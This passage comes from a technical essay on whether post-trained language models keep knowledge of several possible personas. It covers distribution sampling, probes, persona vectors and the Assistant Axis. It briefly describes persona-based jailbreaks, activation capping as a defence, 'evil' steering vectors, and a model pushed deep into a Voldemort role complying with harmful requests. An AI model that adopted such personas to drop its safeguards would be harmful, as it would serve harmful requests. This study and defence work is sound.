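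GPT-4o seems to have composed each list of 20 as a whole rather than sampling the items independently. When it was asked for a list of one, its error was 0.30 to 0.60, as large as before. Items appeared in nearly the same order across repeated lists, and the lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. A tester who asks for twenty possible next diary entries in one reply may likewise get the model's description of the possibilities instead of twenty independent continuations.

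Newer models vary a good deal. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 used 59 of the 100 numbers and gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in every call. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 448 sampling problems. A model passes a problem if a lenient statistical test can't distinguish 100 of its answers from the true distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, while a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters passed 18%.

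These results show that sampling fails, but they are much weaker evidence that the models have knowledge that doesn't appear in their samples. The prompts stated the probabilities, and a model can describe a stated distribution by repeating it.

### The effect of post-training

Base models sample better. Jang and colleagues compared three of them with their post-trained versions on the same five targets, and these were the average distances:

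| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models are not reliable either. All three missed by at least 0.30 on two targets that spread the probability unevenly over five options. Post-training also improved accuracy in one case, where post-trained Llama came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target and its base model only within 0.15. Mistral's post-training reportedly consisted of imitating example answers, without reinforcement learning from human preferences, so the loss of sampling accuracy does not depend on that kind of reinforcement learning.

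OLMo-2 has a public checkpoint from each stage of training, and the error grows with every stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each stage starts from the previous one's result, so these figures don't show what each stage would do to a base model by itself.

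Qwen2.5-Coder is a control for the possibility that any further training would have had the same effect, because its makers trained the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203.

The comparison in the table has a weakness, which is that the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the post-trained models saw none. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test with a fixed prompt and changed only the network's parameters, written θ:

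$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the post-trained model, and 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. At these three values of α, the error was 0.198, 0.459 and 0.519 for Qwen2.5, and 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410 for the first stage of OLMo-2's post-training. The difference in prompts can't account for these increases.

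Post-training changed describing far less than sampling. The base version of Llama could already write lists of 20 that missed the targets by only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.06 for the post-trained version, so the gap between describing and sampling arose mainly because sampling got worse. Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast in token probabilities. When asked for a random digit, the base version of OLMo 3 gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, whereas the reasoning version gave 69% to 3.

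The training data also affects how much variety a model loses. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning at its first stage, where it learned from reasoning written by only two other models. The version that answers directly started from that narrowed model, but after training on examples from more sources, its variety was only 38% below the base model's. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning lost 7%. Some of the loss came from the disappearance of wrong answers. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

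Fine-tuning does not always reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that additional fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the right amount of variety whether it starts with too much or too little.

### Opinion surveys

Surveys test knowledge better because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, in a separate call for each, given the persona's race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance between the pooled answers and the real distribution was 0.46. When GPT-4o instead stated the percentages for the whole population in one reply, the distance was 0.22. The model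 may have seen some of the published results in training, but that would also count as knowledge.

In 57 of 100 cases, a persona gave the same answer all 50 times it was asked a question. A description with six attributes fits thousands of people who disagree with each other, so the answers should vary, even though any one person would tend to repeat theirs. Suppose that 60% of the people who fit each description agree with some statement. If the model gives every persona the most likely answer for its description, all 100 personas agree with the statement, and the pooled result is off by 0.4. This is the same mistake as always answering A for the 70/30 target.

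The personas' error was still 0.48 when Jang and colleagues based them on people who had actually answered each question, so a poor choice of personas does not explain it. Describing the distribution was more accurate than using personas even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, with an error of 0.34 against 0.49, so the advantage was not limited to questions where the model knew the answers well. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, saw the same pattern with personas based on 2,414 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values. The personas' separate answers were concentrated on one option, while a single request for the whole distribution gave a realistic spread.

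Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had already named the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it the knowledge-to-simulation gap, in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They had models predict how groups such as Democrats or the people of a given country had answered surveys. GPT-4's stated percentages were at a distance of 0.229 from the real ones, a string of 30 simulated answers was at 0.278, and the token probabilities of the answer letters were at 0.550. The first two figures differ partly because the string is short. Even 30 draws from the correct distribution would be 0.115 away on average.

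A description can also score well just because it is flat. People disagree about most survey questions, so an answer that spreads its percentages across all the options will rarely be far off. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports that the percentages stated by one OLMo model matched Mongolia's answers better than those of almost any other country, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly, and so were the model's percentages. Across three models, the most likely answer in the stated distribution was about as close to the public's most common answer as the most likely next token was, so the advantage of describing came from the shape of the distribution.

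Meister and colleagues' results suggest that flatness is only part of the explanation. Giving every option the same probability would have produced an error of 0.363, clearly worse than GPT-4's 0.229. On the two sets of questions that people also attempted, GPT-4's error was 0.204, while the people, who were guessing the views of various groups, had an error of 0.250. So the stated percentages contain information about public opinion, though comparing them only with pooled personas will exaggerate how much.

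It is unclear whether a model's samples are a distorted version of the knowledge behind its descriptions. If post-training only sharpened the distribution that the model describes, the most likely answer would stay the same, as it does when the temperature is lowered. Liu and colleagues found that the two distributions disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of World Values Survey questions. Some of these disagreements may be near-ties that a small error would reverse. In the other cases, the description and the samples must differ in more than sharpness, and the model may be describing what it knows about a group of people while its own answers draw on something else.

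### Models that sample better than they describe

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) compared sampled and described distributions on nine tasks, including economic games and a personality questionnaire. It scored models by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's probability would have to move along the answer scale to match people's. In single-round games, sampled moves by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average distance of 21.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, while its described distributions had a distance of 5.4. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 26.7 and 8.9. Most general-purpose models showed this pattern, though not on every task. Claude Opus 5 did better by sampling when predicting people's ages from their personality scores.

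Centaur-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on records of people's choices in psychology experiments, is the clearest counterexample. It sampled better than it described on all nine tasks. In the single-round games, its distance was 16.9 when sampling and 32.3 when describing. Its samples had 93% of the standard deviation of the human answers, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. It ranked last at describing among the 17 models that Huang and colleagues tested both ways. Three other models trained on human behaviour sampled better on some tasks and described better on others.

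Centaur shows that post-training does not have to remove a model's ability to sample. A likely reason is that its training data record many people facing the same choice and choosing differently, so the model learns to spread probability across the options, whereas instruction data mostly teach one good answer to each request. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two other models on a broad collection of behavioural data, the models' distributional scores improved by 46% and 63%. Centaur still describes distributions poorly, so a tester who only asked it for percentages would wrongly conclude that it knew little about how people behave.

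### Samples that all show one character

Applying these results to personas is an inference, because they concern random numbers and survey answers rather than speakers. When GPT-4o picks a number, the speaker is almost certainly the Assistant, and saying 42 may be one of its habits. If so, the token probabilities correctly predict what the Assistant says, and we can't infer anything about uncertainty over speakers from the narrow range of answers. The survey results are closer to the diary case, because the description doesn't specify what sort of person is answering, and the model should spread its answers accordingly.

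Suppose that a post-trained model states the diary's posterior correctly, but all 100 of its sampled continuations are in the sailor's voice. The diary's log odds of sailor against teacher were about 1.08 nats. If post-training multiplied them by 17, the same factor as for GPT-4o's log odds of A against B, only about one continuation in a hundred million would be in the teacher's voice. No practical number of samples would reveal the teacher, even if the network still had the information that makes a teacher a plausible author.

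The continuations show that the next-speaker weight on the sailor is close to 1, but the authorship weights could still be spread over all three candidates. A post-trained model whose samples all show one character may therefore still represent several. The persona collapse seen in earlier experiments doesn't show that the other personas have disappeared from the network.

The stated percentages don't prove that they remain, either. A model could produce correct percentages from general knowledge about who keeps diaries, just as it can report the views of a country it has never been asked to imitate. Continuations from the base model are a useful comparison, but base models also sample some distributions badly, and post-training may have changed which author the model favours.

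Rewording the prompt offers another check. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the survey options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description. This reduced the error of GPT-4o's pooled answers from 0.46 to 0.36. Varying only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect, though this was tested on fewer of the questions. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, rewording reduced the distance between the pooled answers and the distribution the model itself described from 0.51 to 0.29. The pooled answers were then closer to that distribution than to a uniform one, which suggests that the added variety was not just noise. On five open-ended questions, such as the respondent's occupation, paraphrasing raised the entropy of four models' answers by 0.98 nats on average.

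For the diary, a tester could vary the sentence that introduces the passage and pool the continuations. If the teacher appears under some introductions, the model can evidently continue the diary as a teacher. The share of continuations for each writer still can't be read as a posterior, because the model may put nearly all its probability on one writer under each introduction. The averages over 100 contexts in the interview experiments have the same limitation. Raising the temperature or lengthening the backstory can also add variety, but *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that this makes each simulated person answer more randomly, which is no substitute for stable differences between people.

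A network's activations may hold information that its outputs don't show. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a possible example from an OLMo 3 model. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the model's accuracy at recalling information from its context fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a classifier that read the same information from the model's activations showed no detectable trend. This doesn't prove that the information stayed intact, and recalling an item from the context is much simpler than judging whether a speaker is more likely to be a sailor or a teacher.

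## Reading personas from a model's internal activations

A network's activations may contain information about other possible authors even when all its samples are in the sailor's voice. For each token, a transformer builds up a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds. In Llama-3.1-8B this vector has 4,096 entries. The next-token probabilities depend on the text only through such vectors, so any information about the diarist that affects the next word must be in them. To find this information, a tester needs texts whose authors are known.

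### From labelled texts to a score

The tester collects diary passages by known sailors, teachers and teenagers, runs the model over each one, and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe for several candidates is a softmax classifier fitted to these vectors:

$$q(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot h + b_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{w_{c'}\cdot h + b_{c'}}}.$$

Each candidate c has a list of weights w_c, one for each entry of h, and a constant b_c. Fitting adjusts the weights and constants to maximise the average logarithmic score on the labelled texts. The outputs sum to 1 and estimate the fraction of texts with such activations that each candidate wrote, in a collection like the training set.

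A simpler method subtracts one candidate's average activations from another's:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{sailor}} - \bar h_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad z = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The direction v runs from the typical teacher to the typical sailor, and z is a new text's position along it, measured as a length rather than a probability. For longer lists of personas, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) subtracts the average over all personas from each persona's average, which gives each persona its own direction. A text can then score highly for several personas at once.

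Converting z into a probability requires knowing how the scores are distributed for each type of author. Suppose that, measured from the midpoint, sailors' texts average +1 and teachers' −1, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a sailor wrote the text are then 2z plus the log prior odds. With equal priors, a text at z = 0.69 has odds of about 4 to 1 in favor of the sailor, or a probability of about 0.8.

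*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that comparing h with each candidate's average by cosine similarity can miss persona information that a linear probe recovers. This happens because the information lies in a small number of directions, while cosine similarity measures the angle between whole vectors.

The choice of layer also matters. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared the similarities between traits in a model's activations with those in human data. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two matched best at layer 20 for all three ways of prompting the model. Earlier work on unrelated traits had also selected layer 20.

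The choice of token determines what the readout describes. The model predicts the next word from the activations at the last token of the diary. An average over a whole reply is less noisy but describes text the model has already written. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes for a user's age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, and added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's introduction. Such a sentence may lead the network to compute an answer it otherwise wouldn't, so this method is somewhat like asking the model directly. The probes also had a "no information" class, which is a useful addition to any candidate set.

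There were only 442 introductions for socioeconomic status. When vectors have thousands of entries, a linear classifier can nearly always separate a few hundred texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. So only accuracy on held-out texts is informative, and those texts should be by people who do not appear in the training set.

### How the training mix changes the answer

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of texts by sailors and by other people gives a text a 0.8 probability of being by a sailor. If only 10% of the texts to which the tester applies the probe are by sailors, the correct probability is about 0.31. The probe's odds of 4 to 1 assume even prior odds. The true prior odds are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13.

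For any number of candidates, the correction is

$$p(c \mid h) \propto q(c \mid h)\,\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(c)},$$

where π is the mix of authors among the texts of interest and π_train the mix in the training set. For the anonymous diary, an ideal probe trained on equal numbers of sailors, teachers and teenagers would return the weights that ignore the priors, and the correction would restore the posterior.

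Researchers use both kinds of training set. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained two probes for each user attribute, one on all the groups in the data and one on equal numbers from two groups. An output of 0.8 from one probe is not comparable with 0.8 from the other. The correction also assumes that only the proportions have changed. If the sailors in the training data were characters played by a chatbot, reweighting will not make the probe accurate for real sailors.

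The model's own prior is harder to recover. Two networks could both store the log odds of sailor against teacher along one direction, with the second adding 2 to the value for every text because its prior favors sailors. The second network would then write continuations in the sailor's voice more often. But the tester fits the constants b_c to the true authors, which cancels the added 2, so the probes for the two networks give identical outputs. A probe trained on real authorship therefore uses the network's activations to estimate who wrote the text, and removes any bias in the network's own weights, which is part of what the tester wanted to measure. One way around this is to label each text with the character who speaks in the model's own continuation, and train the probe on those labels.

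### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied the difference of means to character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure. Given a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both prompts. The persona vector is the target model's average activation over the tokens of responses that show the trait, minus its average over the tokens of responses that do not. The researchers use the vector from the layer where adding it changes behaviour most.

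*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows the same protocol with 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gives only 100 responses for each persona. A judge model then discards any response that is incoherent or fails to show the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found vectors for seven traits (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour) in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

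Before the model writes a reply, projecting the last prompt token's activations onto the vector gives a score that predicts how strongly the next speaker will show the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether such scores vary with the strength of the trait, using system prompts that another model had written to express each trait at one of five levels. The level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variance in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. The test used 25 prompts per trait, and a prompt that describes a very funny speaker may raise the humour score simply by mentioning humour.

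Base models do not follow system prompts, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes a character called Alex in the third person and has the model continue a story about what Alex would do. This method yielded usable persona vectors 0.22% of the way through OLMo-3-7B's pre-training. A tester can therefore compare a chatbot's activations with those of the base model behind it.

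A diarist can be both humorous and impolite, so trait scores are not weights on a candidate set. The textbook describes ten vectors for the two ends of five standard personality dimensions. Vectors for opposite ends of a dimension pointed in nearly opposite directions (the cosine similarity between "outgoing" and "solitary" was −0.84), while vectors for different dimensions were close to independent. A text's scores on such vectors could be the profile of one character or the average profile of several, and there is no way to tell which from the scores alone.

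### The Assistant Axis

Whole characters are closer to what a candidate set contains. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from engineer to ghost. Each model gave 1,200 responses per role, answering 240 questions under each of five system prompts. A judge model separated full role-play from responses in which the model still called itself an AI. For each kind of response, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, which gave one or two points per role.

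They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. A few directions covered most of the variation between roles. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that covering 70% of it took four directions in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the first direction had bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant was within 3% of the full range from one end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

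Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. A position on the axis is a single number, so it cannot give the weights on three or more candidates, which require at least two log odds. In their results, for example, the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening exchanges with Qwen, and equivalent sets for the other models, position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the next question, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

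The position also changes during a conversation. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding and drifted away in therapy-like talks and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The position seems to reflect a reaction to the current request more than a belief built up over many turns, but the two are hard to separate because a user's successive messages tend to resemble each other.

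The persona directions accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across 18,777 replies from real chats. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. The leading direction also depends on the list of personas. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a list that included a refusing persona, a frustrated one and one that writes with emoji, and the leading direction separated refusal from frustration.

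When Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's role-played responses through its base model, they found nearly the same directions as in Gemma itself, but some of the agreement may come from the two models having processed identical text. Pushing base models along the axis gives better evidence that it predates post-training. After a push towards the Assistant end, the base models more often completed "My job is to" by describing a therapist or a consultant.

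### Individual writers

Roles such as ghost and demon are extreme, and averaging over 1,200 responses removes most other differences. Real people are less distinct than these roles. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) represented each of several thousand writers by a latent of 128 numbers, which a small adapter converts into 24 vectors placed in front of the prompt. They adjusted the numbers until a frozen model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, predicted the person's posts well. The latent is an input to the model, whereas a probe reads activations the model has computed. It serves the same purpose as the description in likelihood scoring, but it contains no words and is fitted to one person.

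The training used no personality labels. Afterwards, Cho and Cheong trained linear probes to predict the four axes of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire from the latents of held-out people. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random person from one side of an axis above a random person from the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was 0.74 for thinking against feeling, 0.69 for extraversion against introversion, and 0.65 and 0.64 for the other two axes. The four directions were almost perpendicular to each other.

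None of the ten directions along which the latents varied most correlated significantly with any of the four axes. Personality was therefore linearly readable without being the main difference between writers, and a tester who looked only at those ten directions would have missed it. The lack of a correlation is less certain than the linear readability. The largest correlation was 0.39, which would ordinarily be significant among 120 people, the number of Myers–Briggs writers in the main tests. The analysis may have covered fewer people, and a moderate link between personality and one of the ten directions remains possible.

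The model uses the information in the latents. When it answered interview questions with a held-out person's latent in front of the prompt, a scorer trained on human writing recovered that person's Myers–Briggs type from its answers with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.47 when the latent was someone else's. Two other collections, labelled with standard personality scales, gave much weaker results for every method the researchers tried.

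### What the words already give away

In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences of characters and words from the same conversations, without using a language model, and reached 92% to 98%. The conversations had been role-played to reveal each attribute, so word counts alone could identify it. Garg concludes that the original accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

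Garg's remedy is to report a probe's score R relative to a floor, the score obtainable from simple features of the text, and a ceiling, the best score obtainable from the whole text:

$$U = \frac{R - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

If a probe identifies the sailors' diaries with 85% accuracy, a word count reaches 80%, and the best possible accuracy from the text is 90%, then U is 0.5. The same probe accuracy would mean much less if the word count reached 84%.

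Testing a probe on a different subject from the one it was trained on lowers the score that a classifier can get from words alone. Garg trained probes to detect whether a statement is true using comparisons of numbers, then tested them on translations from Spanish. The word-based classifier fell to chance, while the probes still scored 97%. The same design would suit the diary. A probe trained on sailors writing about the sea should also recognise sailors writing about shopping, which a list of nautical words could not do.

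The probes do far worse on real conversations than on role-played ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested Gemma and Llama on two collections of real conversations, scoring the probes by F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a probe finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The best F1 scores were about 70 out of 100 with two balanced groups and about 40 with all the groups. The probes beat guessing in some of the later layers, except in one case. The models may infer little about their users, or most conversations may reveal too little to infer from. Knowing the highest score possible on these conversations would help to decide between the two explanations.

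A low score is also weak evidence that the information is missing. Garg discusses a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored 74%, below the floor of 80%. When researchers relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe scored 99%. A probe for "sailor" could fail in the same way if the network represents authors using different categories.

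When probes work, they can track a change of speaker. The LessWrong post *do llms change their minds about their users and know it* tested conversations in which one user is replaced by another of a different age. The age probes switched immediately if the first user announced they were leaving. Without an announcement, the probes usually took one or two turns to switch, and they switched fastest when the new user was an adolescent.

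### A persona described and a persona speaking

If all the training texts about sailors are also by sailors, a probe meant to detect sailors as authors may instead detect sailors as a subject. The sentence "The sailor who lodges with us came home drunk again" is about a sailor but probably by somebody else. To separate author from subject, the training set needs texts by teachers about sailors and texts by sailors about teachers.

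The network can also use the same internal features to represent a trait in different speakers, which adds to the problem. *The persona selection model* cites work on features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features are active when the model reads text in which people display those traits, and they produce the same traits in the Assistant when researchers strengthen them. A high reading for sarcasm might therefore reflect sarcasm in the user's message, in a quoted character's speech, or in the reply the model is about to write.

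In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation from Lu and colleagues' study in which Qwen 3 32B comes to describe itself as conscious, and held the activations near the Assistant end of the axis whenever the model was writing. The readings on the model's replies stayed near that end, as intended, but the readings on the user's words hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the axis seems to describe the user at the user's tokens. So for a diary pasted into a chat, a tester should read the author's persona at the diary's tokens and the next speaker's at the start of the reply, rather than averaging over both.

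A model can also adopt a persona to different degrees. According to work that Beckmann and Butlin review, a helpful Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character complies. Both would write like Voldemort, so a probe for style alone would not distinguish them.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. To establish that the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the text changes. The usual method is steering, which Bigelow and colleagues also used. Adding the "evil" vector to the activations makes replies more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so. When Lu and colleagues cast Qwen as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they also steered it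 away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

A large push can create a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so a change of behaviour proves only that the direction is capable of affecting the text. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues devised, is a more careful intervention. It leaves the activations alone unless their position on the axis falls below a threshold τ, and then moves them just far enough to reach it:

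$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\, 0),$$

where v has length 1. With τ near the Assistant's typical position, capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that assign the model a character willing to break its rules) by nearly 60%, without lowering combined performance on four tests of ability. The low positions that occur naturally under these prompts must therefore contribute to the harmful answers.

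Beckmann and Butlin changed a model's activations while keeping every word of the conversation the same. A transformer stores some of its computations for earlier tokens, and later tokens draw on them. In a conversation where Qwen had come to speak as a conscious being, they shifted the stored values for its past replies by about 15% towards the Assistant. They then asked ten times who it was. Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. Since the text was identical, the difference can only have come from the stored activations, though this result is from a single conversation.

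Even successful steering does not show that a vector is the direction the network relies on. The earliest vectors in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, yet they still steered the finished chatbot. The best layer for probing may also differ from the best layer for steering. The demographic probes on real conversations did best in later layers, whereas the steering studies that Beckmann and Butlin review found strong effects in a narrow band of central layers and almost none in late ones.

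To get weights this way, a tester would have to measure how much a given shift in activations changes the continuations. If shifting the diary's activations one unit towards the sailor raises the log odds of a continuation in the sailor's voice by 2 nats, the tester can convert differences in z between unaltered texts into differences in next-speaker log odds, provided the relationship is linear. Bigelow and colleagues' equation, in which a shift adds a fixed amount to the log odds, suggests that the relationship is sometimes linear, at least for moderate shifts and yes/no answers.

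### Halfway between the sailor and the teacher

Suppose the diary's activations lie exactly midway between the averages for sailors and for teachers. In the bell-curve example, z is 0 and the probe returns 0.5 for each. This could mean that the model gives even odds to a sailor and a teacher, or that it assigns high probability to one blended character, such as a retired sailor who teaches navigation. Even odds would fall at the midpoint if the network stores log odds along the direction, and the navigation teacher would fall there if it stores how sailor-like and how teacher-like a person is. The probe has no output for "both at once" because its training labels contained no such people.

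The midpoint may also be an artefact of averaging. The mean over a passage's tokens can fall halfway because half the sentences are about ships and half are about lessons. The researcher can check this by plotting the reading for each token. Lu and colleagues average up to 1,200 responses for each role, and a reader can't tell from that average alone whether the responses cluster near it or on either side of it.

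It is unclear whether blends are common. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence that activations settle into a few separate regions, including the Assistant and an "evil" persona, and tend to stay there. They also think ordinary roles are shallower and layered on top of these regions, so even if they are right, a sailor and a teacher might blend into each other. Either way, a straight line between two states may not be the right path. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026) treats a model's beliefs about a list of numbers as points on a curved surface in activation space. The midpoint of a straight line between two such points can lie off the surface, where it may not match any belief the model would normally have.

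Longer continuations can distinguish even odds from a blend. Suppose we sample fifty continuations of the diary and apply the probe again at the end of each. Under even odds, about half the readings should move towards the sailor and half towards the teacher, while their average stays near the middle. If the speaker is a blend, such as a navigation teacher, most of the readings should themselves stay near the middle. The aye-and-nay test can check this without the probe, since two utterances from one continuation should agree more often under even odds than with a single blended speaker. Readings could also drift to the two ends because the model merely reinforces its own early words, so the readings after the first few sentences matter as much as the last.

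Another test is to add a sentence that a sailor is nine times as likely to write as a teacher. If the midpoint represents even odds, the reading should shift to 0.9 sailor and 0.1 teacher, but if it represents a blend, such as a navigation teacher, it should move much less, because a navigation teacher might well have written the same sentence. The tester can also copy the midpoint activations into a neutral context, such as "The following is from a diary", and sample from there. Two distinct kinds of diarist would favour even odds, while a single kind who writes about both ships and lessons would favour the blend. Nobody appears to have run these tests on the personas of a large model. Small transformers trained on known sources are an easier place to start, because researchers can compare their hidden states with an exact posterior.

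## Tests on transformers trained with a known mixture of sources

Researchers generate the training data themselves, so they know every source, its prior and the probability it assigns to any sequence. They can then calculate the posterior that a readout should return, which nobody can do for a real diary and a large language model.

### The design

1. Fix a set of sources, such as a few dice with different biases, and a prior over them.
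2. Draw a source at random and generate a sequence from it, without including a label.
3. Repeat this many times and train a small transformer from scratch to predict each next symbol.
4. Give the trained network new sequences, calculate the exact posterior after every symbol, and compare it with the network's outputs and activations.

Training uses the logarithmic score, so the best predictions are the true conditional probabilities, which the mixture formula gives for these data. A well-trained network's outputs should therefore match the mixture's, however the network computes them. But its activations may not encode the weights on the sources, because a rule that doesn't involve sources can give the same outputs, as the example of the ayes and nays showed.

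Suppose there are two dice with equal priors. Die A shows a six half the time, die B shows a one half the time, and every other face has probability 0.1 on each die. After a six, another six and a one,

$$p(A \mid 6,6,1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.025}{0.030} \approx 0.83.$$

| Rolls so far | Weight on die A | Probability that the next roll is a six |
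|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 6, 6 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 6, 6, 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The one cancels a six, and the order of the rolls doesn't matter. A two, three, four or five would leave the weights unchanged, because both dice show those faces equally often.

### Hidden concepts in documents

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) ask why a model trained only to predict text can pick up a task from a few examples in its context. They suggest that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, which goes from name to nationality to occupation. A model must infer the concept to predict the document well, and it can infer a task from examples in the same way.

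In their theory, each concept is a hidden Markov model. This is a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its state. A prompt made of separate examples contains jumps that no biography would make, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps could favour the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the most likely prediction still becomes the right one as examples accumulate, provided that for every wrong concept θ

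$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here θ* is the right concept, k is the number of tokens in an example, and KL_j is the average amount by which token j raises the log-likelihood of θ* relative to θ. The terms on the right bound how much the jumps can reduce this advantage. If each token adds 0.5 nats and a jump can subtract up to 3, the examples need at least seven tokens. The same reasoning applies to a context made of short quotations from one person, where each quotation has to add more evidence about the person than the break before it removes.

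One test of the theory used networks trained on about 10 million tokens from an equal mixture of five hidden Markov models. Given 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 symbols, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers predicted the right symbol 60%, 81% and 85% of the time. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96%. The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same loss on held-out documents like those in training, so models that predict such documents equally well can still differ in how well they infer from examples.

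Extra examples in the prompt no longer helped when Xie and colleagues trained on a single concept, or when the examples came from concepts absent from training. These results show that the mixture in the training data matters, but Xie and colleagues measured accuracy on the most likely next symbol. A network can predict that symbol correctly even if the weights it gives the concepts are badly distorted. Reordering four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

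### Belief states in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the probabilities inside the network. They used one source at a time, so the uncertainty was about which hidden state the source was in.

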